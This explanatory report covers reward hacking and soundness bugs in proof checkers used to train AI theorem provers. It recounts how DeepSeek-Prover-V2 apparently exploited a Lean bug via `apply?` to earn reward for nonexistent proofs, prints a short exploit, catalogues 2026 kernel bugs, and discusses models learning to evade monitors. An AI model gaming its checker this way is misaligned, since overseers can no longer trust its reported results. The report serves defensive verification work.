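| Lean's `#print axioms` | Every axiom behind a theorem, including unfinished proofs and `native_decide` | Theorems that entered Lean's records without a kernel check |
| Rocq's `Print Assumptions` | Axioms and admitted lemmas behind a theorem, and disabled termination checks | Reliance on compiled code through `native_compute` |
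| Dafny's `audit` command | Assumptions, axioms, external contracts and methods that may not end | Which proofs depend on them |

None of these checks detects whether a model has changed the theorem or contract itself, so a reward script also needs a comparison like Ma and colleagues'.

Most Lean proofs use one or more of three standard axioms, which the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes as benign, and Rocq developments often assume classical logic. A script should therefore compare the axioms reported for a proof with a list of permitted ones and reject the proof if it uses any others. This is safer than listing forbidden constructs, because it automatically rejects axioms with unfamiliar names.

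Dafny can't give an equivalent report for a single theorem. Its solver doesn't normally produce a proof that can be traced, so `audit` goes through the program's declarations and statements instead. Some verifiers have options that block unproved assumptions. An older version of Dafny had one that turned every assumption into an assertion the verifier had to prove, according to its manual page on linuxmanpag.es. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that rejects `assume` and `admit`.

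Lean's report is only reliable if nothing in the file has interfered with Lean. Tactics are programs that can do anything when they run, including adding a theorem the kernel never checked, so the Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. `lean4checker` catches the simpler tricks by rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel. For serious risks, the reference recommends `comparator`, which also compares the theorem statements with a trusted copy. Even without any such trick, a bug in Lean hid an admitted step in proofs by one trained model.

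GasStationManager suggests including some statements known to be false in the training set, a test that doesn't require a list of loopholes. If the model earns a reward for one, something in the checking has failed. The impossible method `q` accidentally served as such a test. Rute doubts that models would attempt a blatantly false statement, though they might try a less obvious one. GasStationManager also worries that if developers discard each model that gets caught, they may end up with one that has learned to avoid the false statements.

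## A Lean bug that a trained theorem prover exploited

The trained model behind those hidden admitted steps was DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. Its training gave a proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* that the largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems stated in Lean. A version with 7 billion parameters solved 13 that the larger one had not. Its proofs often used the function `Cardinal.toNat`, which never appeared in the larger model's proofs, and the paper described this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

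The paper printed two of these proofs as examples. Within a day of the release, a reader in Jiang's chat thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025) pointed out that neither seemed to prove anything. Both relied on a bug in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used.

### How the theorem went missing

The fault needs two ingredients, and three lines are enough to show it. This example follows one that the Lean contributor Kim Morrison posted:

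```
theorem impossible : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?
```

The tactic `apply?` searches Lean's library for lemmas that might prove the current goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic fills the gap with a placeholder, much as `sorry` does, so the user can continue the proof. Lean then normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`.

The bug also involves `Type _`. Lean sorts types into numbered levels to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets, and the underscore tells Lean to infer the number. Nothing in this theorem determines the number, so Lean normally reports an error.

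Either mistake alone produces a message in Lean 4.9.0, but together they produce none. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the reason through Lean's source code. Lean marks the placeholders it inserts after an error and hides any later error whose text contains one, so that one mistake does not produce a long list of messages. `apply?` inserted a marked placeholder without first reporting an error. The text of the error about levels contained that placeholder, so Lean hid the error. The hidden error still stopped Lean from processing the theorem, so Lean never sent the theorem to the kernel, recorded it, or reached the step that issues the `sorry` warning.

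The file therefore compiles cleanly, but the theorem does not exist. Any later line that uses `impossible` fails because the name is undefined, which is why Morrison called the fault a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug. A mathematician would notice when trying to use the theorem, but the training script never uses it and only checks Lean's verdict before moving on to the next attempt.

`Cardinal.toNat` supplied the missing level in the model's proofs. It converts a cardinal, the size of a possibly infinite set, into a whole number, and cardinals have levels too. A short example in Jiang's thread "proves" that any two whole numbers $n$ and $m$ are equal. It correctly replaces $n$ with `Cardinal.toNat n` and `Cardinal.toNat m` with $m$. The step between them, that `Cardinal.toNat n` equals `Cardinal.toNat m`, is false, and the example uses `apply?` for it.

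### Which checks missed it

Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's previous prover, wrote in the thread that the previous prover's checking script relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new prover's script probably did too. When Lean gives no warning, such a script counts the proof as correct. Several stricter checks would also have accepted the proof.

| Check, in Lean 4.9.0 | Result on the missing theorem |
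|---|---|
| Lean's display in the VS Code editor | No errors or warnings |
| Building the project, with warnings counted as failures | Success |
| `lean4checker` | Success, because there is no theorem to recheck |
| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown constant |
| Rob Lewis's autograder for student homework | Theorem not found in the submission |
| SafeVerify, GasStationManager's checking tool | Theorem not found in the submission |

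The autograder and SafeVerify compare a submission with a reference file that contains the theorem to be proved, so they detect when the theorem is missing from the submission. `#print axioms` exposes the fault only because the command fails. A script that searched its output for `sorryAx` would find nothing and might pass the proof. The script should pass a proof only if the command prints a list of axioms and all of them are permitted.

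Checking the axioms alone isn't enough in Lean 4.19.0. While investigating, Zhu found that an unrelated bug in that version made `#print axioms` list no axioms for a theorem whose proof combined a similar level error with `sorry`. Lean still displayed an error, so a script that both built the file and inspected the axioms would have caught either bug.

The combination that the model used stopped working in Lean 4.13.0, because Lean now carried on after the level error and recorded the theorem, so the usual warning appeared. Zhu then found a variant that still produced no message in the then-current version, and the developers fixed that in 4.20.0-rc3. This is probably why Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the bug to versions before 4.20.0, while posts from the time say it ended with 4.12.0. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a similar fault,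 present up to version 4.33.1, that made Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

### The proofs it affected

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three published proofs that depended on the bug. Two were the PutnamBench examples from the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhu could not run the second because its printed indentation is faulty, but it follows the same pattern. DeepSeek had not released its other PutnamBench proofs, so the true number was probably higher. The revised version of the paper acknowledges that the smaller model used the bug on several PutnamBench problems.

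The third proof was for a miniF2F problem, which asks for a proof that if $n$ non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least $n$. The model tried to derive this from the general rule that the average of $m$ non-negative numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, but it used `apply?` in place of a proof of that rule. Zhu noticed that the model had also misstated the rule. As in the misstated miniF2F problem described earlier, the exponent $1/m$ is a whole-number division, so it becomes 0 for any $m$ above 1. The geometric mean then becomes 1 whatever the numbers are. For two zeros, the rule becomes $0 \ge 1$, which is false, so the line has no valid proof.

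The main results held up. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on all 439 released miniF2F proofs, and it rejected only the one that exploited the bug. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, checked the larger model's 49 proofs with the same tool, and all of them passed. However, the benchmark had misstated two of the problems in a way that made them much easier, so the final count was 47.

It is less clear which model wrote the miniF2F proof. GasStationManager inferred that it was the larger one, because Ren and colleagues credit that model with the miniF2F results. But their table of results shows that they collected nearly all the solutions for this half of the benchmark during an earlier stage of training, and that none of the solutions in this problem's category came from the later attempts. In the earlier stage, a general-purpose model split theorems into steps and a 7-billion-parameter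 prover filled them in. Proofs that Lean accepted then became training examples. If the false proof came from that stage, DeepSeek probably trained on it.

### An audit of new proofs

More than a year later, the smaller model was still producing proofs with admitted steps. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested three provers on PutnamBench and three other benchmarks. They compared plain sampling, in which a model makes independent attempts at a theorem, with a tree search that develops proof plans step by step. Their server compiled each proof and scanned it for `sorry`. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that passed.

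The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Passed the scan | Depended on an admitted step | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

With plain sampling, four times as many attempts produced five more apparent solutions, only one of them real. Tree search found more invalid proofs, but they made up about the same share of its apparent solutions at 128 attempts (43%, against 44% for sampling). The search scores a plan partly by the fraction of attempts that pass the scan, so an invalid proof also draws the search towards the plan that produced it. Each row comes from a single run.

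Vamshi and Yang attribute these proofs to the bug in Lean 4.9.0, but they used Lean 4.15.0, and the failure looks different. Under the original bug, the theorem does not exist, and `#print axioms` reports an unknown name. Here the theorem existed, and the command listed `sorryAx` among its axioms. When Morrison ran the three-line example in 4.15.0, Lean printed the usual warning about `sorry`. The scan was therefore probably the weak point in 2026, because Vamshi and Yang describe it as a search of the source text, and a proof that ends with `apply?` does not contain the word `sorry`.

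The audit found no such proofs from the two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, on any benchmark. The DeepSeek model produced none on miniF2F's test problems or on two sets of physics problems.

*ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, checked the axioms behind all 438 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published and found no admitted steps. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because DeepSeek originally released 439 proofs and had removed the file with the invalid one by August 2025, before the audit. The audit also covered only published files, usually one proof per solved problem, and none from PutnamBench. Vamshi and Yang generated new proofs, and the invalid ones were all on PutnamBench, so the two audits agree on miniF2F.

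Yang and colleagues also looked for proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2, but the files released as its miniF2F proofs contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

### Whether the model learned it

Reinforcement learning would reward this trick heavily if the model found it. DeepSeek used GRPO with 32 attempts per theorem. If Lean accepts $k$ of them, each accepted proof gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(32-k)/k}$. A false proof that is the only success in its group gets about +5.57, while one of 16 successes gets +1, so the push towards a false proof is strongest on theorems that the model can't otherwise prove.

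The three published proofs are weak evidence that this happened. For PutnamBench, DeepSeek made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, more than 600,000 in all, and published only those its checker accepted. A model that sometimes wrote `apply?` when it couldn't finish a proof, and sometimes used cardinals unnecessarily, would occasionally combine the two by accident. The checker would accept these attempts while rejecting the model's other failures.

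The pattern's frequency is better evidence. Ren and colleagues noticed that the smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat` on problems where the larger model never did. Xin had not seen `apply?` in the previous prover's output. Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence but reconsidered after finding that cardinals triggered the same bug, and later described the model as "discovering the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

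The model may not have learned the trick thoroughly. Rute pointed out that a model that had mastered it could have used it on everything, yet only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs contains `apply?`. Another participant suggested that training had not gone on long enough for the trick to take over. A direct test would compare how often the model used the pattern before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of attempts, but outsiders do not have copies of the model from different stages of training.

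Nobody outside DeepSeek can say what the model was "thinking". In GasStationManager's thread on safer training, Rute pointed out that nobody there had seen the reasoning behind these proofs, and that the model might have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step. For the two PutnamBench proofs, there may be no reasoning to see, because the smaller model wrote them in a mode that produces the proof without reasoning first. "Learned" can only mean here that training probably made the pattern more common because it earned reward, which would not require the model to represent the proof as false.

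### Defences during training

The false statements that GasStationManager proposed planting in the training set are meant to detect this kind of fault. If the model uses an exploit on a share $r$ of its attempts at planted statements, the chance of detecting it in $N$ such attempts is $1-(1-r)^N$. With 100 planted statements, 32 attempts at each and an exploit that appears once in a thousand attempts, the chance is about 96%.

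In the miniF2F proof, the model used `apply?` on a rule that was false as written, which supports Rute's view that a model might attempt a false statement if it is not blatantly false. GasStationManager also proposed planting a theorem together with its negation, since at least one of the two must be unprovable and nobody has to know which.

Deciding what to do after an alarm is harder. Suppose a developer trains several models against the same faulty checker and discards each one that proves a planted statement. The remaining models include some that never found the fault and some that exploit it only on statements that look true, and the alarm does not distinguish between them. GasStationManager was unsure whether this would happen in practice. The risk is much smaller if the developer repairs the checker after an alarm and returns to a copy of the model from before the exploit appeared,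 because the exploit is then no longer rewarded. Penalising the model for each planted statement it proves, without repairing the checker, would teach it to recognise planted statements.

A second language model could also read each accepted proof and judge whether the argument makes sense, without running Lean. In May 2025 GasStationManager gave the false miniF2F proof to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both identified the `apply?` line as a gap, but o3 reported errors that did not exist, and Opus 4 missed the rounded exponent. Both then rejected a correct proof, about numbers below 1,000 with exactly three divisors, because they couldn't follow its chained tactics. Current models would probably do better, but a judge that can miss real errors and reject correct proofs is more useful for flagging proofs for inspection than for setting the reward. A prover trained against its verdicts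 would have an incentive to write proofs that merely read well. GasStationManager suggested training the judge with a scoring rule that rewards it most for reporting its true belief, but scoring it would still require knowing whether some of the proofs are correct.

The third defence is to run the strictest available check during training, as both GasStationManager and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend. The check would confirm that the theorem exists, matches the task's statement and depends only on permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts its proof. Lean now has a tool, `comparator`, that does all of this. Any of the tools that compare a submission with a reference file would have given DeepSeek's false proofs a reward of 0.

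Strict checks take longer, and each of DeepSeek's training iterations produced 8,192 proofs. Rute proposed using a fast check during training and running a slower one periodically to look for faults, as well as on all published results. The periodic check would eventually find a fault, but the model could earn rewards from it in the meantime. It may take less compute to run the slow check only on proofs that the fast one accepts, and on all of them, since it only needs to catch false acceptances. Few proofs pass the fast check on hard theorems, where exploits increase reward the most.

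Rute expected such faults to become rare once everyone relied on a small, heavily inspected core. GasStationManager was less confident, partly because anyone who wants guarantees about a running program has to trust the compiler as well as that core.

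## Soundness bugs in kernels and solvers, and independent checking

A soundness bug lets a kernel check and accept a false claim. This differs from the case of DeepSeek's prover, which earned reward for theorems that Lean's kernel never received. The usual demonstration of a soundness bug is a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Like a false assumption, such a proof makes every other statement provable, so a model that found the bug during training could use it to prove that any program meets any specification.

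### What each tool has to get right

An accepted Lean proof can be trusted only if Lean's logic is consistent, because even a correct kernel would accept false proofs if the rules contradicted each other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Mamino, 2026) starts from an earlier result that Lean's logic is equiconsistent with standard set theory plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. A contradiction in either system would therefore produce one in the other, and mathematicians have studied such sets for decades without finding a contradiction. The paper then shows that both systems prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of whole numbers and covers most claims about what a program computes. A flaw in the logic is therefore the least likely source of a false proof, and the Lean bugs described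 below are all mistakes in software.

Lean's official kernel is a C++ program that relies on a compiler, a runtime system that manages memory, and GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), an August 2026 release fixed a runtime bug in which a 32-bit counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. An attacker could extend the resulting memory corruption into a proof of `False`. The release also requires a newer version of GMP because older versions had arithmetic bugs that could make Lean accept wrong results.

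For Dafny and Verus, the trusted base also includes the translator and the SMT solver. If the solver wrongly reports that an obligation has no counterexample, the verifier accepts a false claim.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug of the dangerous kind, in which a solver reports that a formula with solutions has none. TBTL's engineers found it in cvc5, a widely used alternative to Z3, while testing their own verifier for cryptographic programs. They reduced the formula that triggered it to one equation, $2a + b = 4$, which $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ solve. cvc5 has a shortcut for sums of binary digits. If $a$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, then $2a + b$ is at most 3, so it cannot equal 4. The solver applied this shortcut without first checking that $a$ and $b$ were binary digits. The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers merged it in February 2026.

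Dafny and Verus normally use Z3, and the faulty code handles a kind of arithmetic used mainly in cryptography, so the bug probably never affected them. But the cause was an ordinary programming mistake, and similar mistakes are hard to rule out in a program as large as a solver. Z3 can record proofs for a smaller program to recheck, though this would make verification somewhat slower. The translator would remain in the trusted base, because a correct proof of a wrongly translated obligation would still pass the check.

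### Why comparator reads text

*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) presents a one-page "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both `lean4checker` and SafeVerify, two of the tools recommended for checking suspect proofs. A metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file, placed a malformed object where the kernel requires a whole number. No ordinary Lean program can build such an object. The kernel's fast arithmetic then gave contradictory results about whether this "number" was larger than another. The theorem's axiom list contained only one standard axiom.

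`comparator`, the strictest of Lean's checking tools, rejected Hanson's proof. The person checking supplies a trusted file that states the theorem. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox that restricts file access and blocks network access. It then exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain text and reads that text back in a fresh process, where it compares the theorem with the trusted statement, checks the axioms, and passes the proofs to the kernel again. The malformed object came out of the export as an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked.

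SafeVerify instead loaded Lean's compiled files, which can preserve a malformed object. GasStationManager changed SafeVerify within hours to detect the unsafe code behind Hanson's trick. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, argued in the same discussion that this fix could not work in general, because a checker that loads a compiled file puts an attacker's data straight into its own memory, and the kernel cannot inspect every object it is given without slowing down.

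Another participant in the discussion asked why anyone except an AI company should care whether someone could game a Lean proof. The question is fair for most mathematicians, who have no reason to attack their own work, but a training run optimizes for whatever the checker accepts.

### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

Earlier in 2026, experts used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for soundness bugs. It found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and some in independent Lean kernels, but none in Lean's official kernel.

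By July, other people were finding bugs there too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it.

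Another bug surfaced three days later, and this one got past comparator. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof contained no `sorry` and depended on no axioms. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

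The bug concerned inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing the ways to build their values. A tree, for example, might be a node holding a list of smaller trees. This type is called nested because "tree" occurs inside "list" in its own definition. To process a nested type, the kernel generates simpler auxiliary types. If no field of the outer type used one of its parameters, this step dropped the parameter and the kernel never checked it. The parameter could therefore contain an expression that made no sense. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected that expression, but a metaprogram can send definitions directly to the kernel.

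*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) rejects the suggestion that Lean should restrict metaprogramming. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that an attacker could also write compiled files directly or alter memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own. That is the right principle for Lean's developers, but a training script can be stricter. A model asked to prove a program correct rarely needs to write its own metaprograms, so the script could refuse submissions that contain them, in addition to using the kernel's check.

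Security specialists treated the bug as a vulnerability. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list that formal proofs can be used as evidence when certifying avionics and cryptographic hardware, and that a tampered software dependency could introduce a false proof. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities later listed the bug as *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (VulnCheck, 2026). Brossard also quotes de Moura's prediction that this would "keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs.

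In August, Lean's developers found more bugs by searching the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, with help from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists the resulting fixes alongside the two from July. It identifies five definite soundness bugs, two of which affected people who used comparator without a second kernel.

OpenAI's models also found a subtler bug, which Lean's developers fixed later that month. A kernel constantly has to check whether two expressions are equal after computation. Lean's test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. For example, it might accept $A = B$ and $B = C$ but reject $A = C$. The kernel stored the equalities it had accepted by putting equal expressions into one group. After the first two checks, all three expressions were in the same group, so the kernel would then accept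 $A = C$.

Neither answer alone would have led to a false theorem, but using both could. For each inductive type, the kernel generates a recursor, a rule for defining functions and proving statements by induction. The exploit made the kernel use one answer for the recursor's type and the other for its computation rules. The type then required an induction hypothesis that the rules left out, which made it possible to prove `False`. The fix stores each answer separately, so the order of the questions no longer matters.

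The same release repaired the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition. Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must stop programs from extracting different data from them. In some cases the test returned "not a proposition" when it should have reported an error, so the kernel did not apply this restriction.

The fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits published in September relied on a different bug, outside the kernel. Lean has a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole original string. The proof used `native_decide` to derive a contradiction from the two results, so `#print axioms` would have revealed its reliance on compiled code. Trail of Bits noticed the mismatch while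 trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

The table shows who found each fault and which checks would have stopped it.

| Fault | Found by | Stopped by comparator with only the official kernel? | Stopped by nanoda, an independent kernel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed number, January | Hanson | Yes | Not reported |
| First July bug | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Not reported |
| Nested types, July | Kumar, with AI assistance | No | Only by the newest version |
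| Inconsistent equality answers, August | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | No | Yes |
| Faulty proposition test, August | OpenAI's models produced an exploit | Not reported | No |
| String function, September | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | Yes, unless the task permits the extra axiom | Not a kernel bug |

None of these reports describes a model that found a bug while training on ordinary proofs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts designed to look that way. Lean's release note on the Collatz bug presents Kumar's proof as a demonstration, which fits Breitner's description. It is less clear how OpenAI's models found all the bugs the company reported. De Moura's account suggests a deliberate search, but outsiders have asked whether some of the bugs first appeared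 as reward hacking, and OpenAI's training records are not public.

### Fooling two checkers at once

Lean stores the complete proof of each theorem, so anybody can write a second kernel to recheck the proof. The best-known such kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof would have to pass both kernels, and two programmers working separately should rarely make the same mistake.

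Yet the Collatz proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version did inspect the place that the official kernel skipped, but it had a bug that left the name of a type unchecked in one kind of expression. Bailey's project had received a report of that bug and fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar's proof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place where the official kernel never looked. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the nature of the Lean bug makes such combinations possible. The unchecked place can hold anything, including an expression that another checker wrongly accepts.

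According to de Moura, Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. This possibility matters for training because developers often keep one version of a checker for a whole project, as DeepSeek did with Lean 4.9.0, while public bug reports and test files describe how to make it accept invalid proofs. A model with web access or recent enough training data could learn a working exploit from them.

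A proof can also fool two kernels if both contain the same mistake, as nanoda and the official kernel did with the faulty proposition test. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a third kernel, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types was ported from the official code. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, a page on the Kernel Arena, a public site that runs many Lean kernels on the same test proofs, lists two independent kernels that accept the August recursor exploit. Nanoda, lean4lean and most of the others reject it.

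A rough calculation shows why shared mistakes matter. Suppose each kernel has an exploitable bug of its own with probability $q$, that all of them share one with probability $s$, and that an attacker can always combine separate bugs into one proof. With $k$ kernels, a false proof that passes them all exists with probability

$$1 - (1-s)(1-q^k).$$

If $q$ is 20% and $s$ is 5%, this is 24% for one kernel, 8.8% for two and 5.8% for three. It never falls below 5%, however many kernels a developer adds. These numbers are invented, and combining bugs is often impossible, but with similar values the second kernel still helps a lot, and after that most of the remaining risk comes from shared mistakes.

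In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that even the second kernel is worthwhile. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Storing complete proofs takes a lot of memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Isabelle follows an older design in which theorems are a protected data type that only the inference rules can create, so it can discard each proof once the proof is finished.

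The events of that summer partly contradicted him. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the programming mistakes that OpenAI found in July, and later both exploits of the recursor bug. These attacks show that a second kernel would have blocked the reward in most cases. They do not show an independent checker exposing a false proof that people had believed, because researchers planned the attacks and ran them against nanoda afterwards.

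### Kernels that come with a proof

Two kernels can share a mistake, but a kernel proved correct could not contain the kind of programming error seen in 2026. Carneiro's lean4lean is meant to become such a kernel. It combines a working checker with a formal description of Lean's logic, written in Lean, and the goal is to prove that the checker follows the description. When the Collatz bug appeared, the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura says that finishing it would have exposed the bug.

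Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, first asked Claude to build a version of the nanoda checker that justified each of its steps in a separate, simpler logic as it ran. This version could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. He then switched to proving the checker itself correct, so that it would not have to justify each step. The result is con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under his close supervision.

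The proof works by translating Lean into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and an expression of that type becomes a member of the set. `False` becomes the empty set. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that everything con-leche accepts has such a translation. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This guarantee still assumes that the set theory is consistent, which no proof can establish without assuming something at least as strong. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof triggered it. The most practical gap is that Lean's compiler could translate con-leche, a Lean program, wrongly. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that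 the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

Con-leche executes about 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel and checks all of Mathlib in around 100 seconds on eight threads. Since October, Lean has included it together with con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all four, as well as a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, the people who rushed to check it used con-leche. Breitner reported in early December that an AI-written completion of lean4lean's proof was rumoured to exist, although nobody had published it.

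Very large proofs are still hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and de Moura says the present way of running external kernels does not scale to projects of this size. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that its author ran out of memory compiling the proof on an ordinary machine and had to borrow one from Anthropic with 96 cores and 500 GB. Proofs about short programs do not have this problem, so it hardly affects training on the benchmarks described so far.

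Checking a proof with more kernels does not show that the theorem means what its title suggests. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a deliberately faulty formal statement of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement used truncated subtraction in place of an exact equality, so the pair 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on comparator's public website accepted the proof. Testing the statement on 20 reveals the error, because it accepts 3 and 3, which add up to 6.

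### A wager on 48 hours of scrutiny

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 for charity on whether experts could miss a flaw in an AI proof for 48 hours. One is a formal-methods researcher with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms professionally. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it but take 48 hours or more to find that it is wrong. Bugs in Lean and misstated theorems both count as flaws.

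The researcher argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proof checking, because it gives an automatic reward, and that reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat. A model can also hide an exploit in millions of lines of code that nobody will read. In the researcher's experience, security claims tend to fail in ways nobody anticipated, and some attacks have used the physics of memory chips to change stored data.

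The metaprogrammer agrees with much of this, and expects both more soundness bugs and models that exploit them, but disagrees about how well an exploit can be hidden. An exploit that passes comparator has to work as a plain list of definitions and proofs, which experts can load safely and examine with any number of tools. A trick built to fool a kernel tends to look wrong when examined another way. For instance, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it immediately. The code needed to tamper with Lean is also distinctive enough that a text search will often find it.

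The Collatz proof is the closest thing to a test, but it is inconclusive. The bug report came three days after publication, though it is unclear how long any expert had been looking. The proof also claimed to refute a conjecture that most mathematicians believe, which invites suspicion. A false proof of something that everyone expects to be true would probably be accepted more easily.

Since the bet began, verified kernels have made it much harder for the researcher to win through a kernel bug. The researcher could still win with a misstated theorem, a possibility the metaprogrammer concedes having said little about. Xena's example is a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long, which an AI system from the company Axiom produced. Understanding the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had not met anyone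 who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Karazoupis's trick was easy to expose because anyone can try the number 20, but there is no such quick test for a statement that rests on thousands of lines of definitions.

Both bettors say that their real concern is what such training does to the model. Suppose a developer rewards proofs that pass the kernel and penalises those that a monitoring system flags as suspicious. Training then favours exploits that look like honest mathematics, because they get full reward and a reviewer would not recognise them. A model that learned to get past both the kernel and the monitors could probably mislead people too, including on tasks unrelated to Lean. GasStationManager's worry about planted false statements concerned a smaller version of the same problem.

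Training can only reinforce an exploit that occurs, so the risk depends on how often a model finds a usable bug. As of 2026, there is no public record of this happening with a kernel bug, but DeepSeek's prover shows that a model can exploit a weaker script around the kernel instead. The easiest protection is to make successful exploits rare from the start by using a current checker, adding a second kernel of independent design and banning metaprograms in submissions. If the two kernels disagree about a proof, the developer also learns that one of them has a bug before the model has collected many rewards for exploiting it.

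## Where verified programs still fail when they run

Even if the specification is faithful, the proof is genuine and the checker has no bugs, the proof covers only the program text in the verifier's own language, not the code that runs. Dafny translates an accepted program into C#, Java or another ordinary language, and the translator has not been proven correct. Lean compiles programs through C, and the string function behind September's fake proof had a compiled version that behaved differently from its logical definition. The verified program differs most from what runs when it is only a model of the software that people use.

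### A verified model of a bug fix

In one *SWE-Proof* issue, the Python plotting library Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The benchmark's Lean version of the task asks for the smallest box that contains every point in a list. The verified program loops over the points and widens the box as needed. The real fix, however, is a change to Matplotlib's Python code.

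Lean doesn't check that the Python code matches the Lean version. The Python code calls an existing function that can thin out the points, while the Lean version assumes, as an axiom, that this function returns the same points in the same order in its keep-everything mode. Lean also computes with exact fractions, while Python's floating-point numbers are rounded and can be infinite. The proof applies to the patch only if the patch makes the same change as the verified loop.

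The benchmark therefore guarantees that a patch resolves the issue if the model program verifies and the patch is equivalent to it. The researchers tested equivalence for their own reference solutions by running each verified program against the repaired function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Nagini programs are already Python, so a script can run them after stripping the annotations. For Lean, an agent first had to translate the program into Python, a step the researchers call the weakest link in the guarantee.

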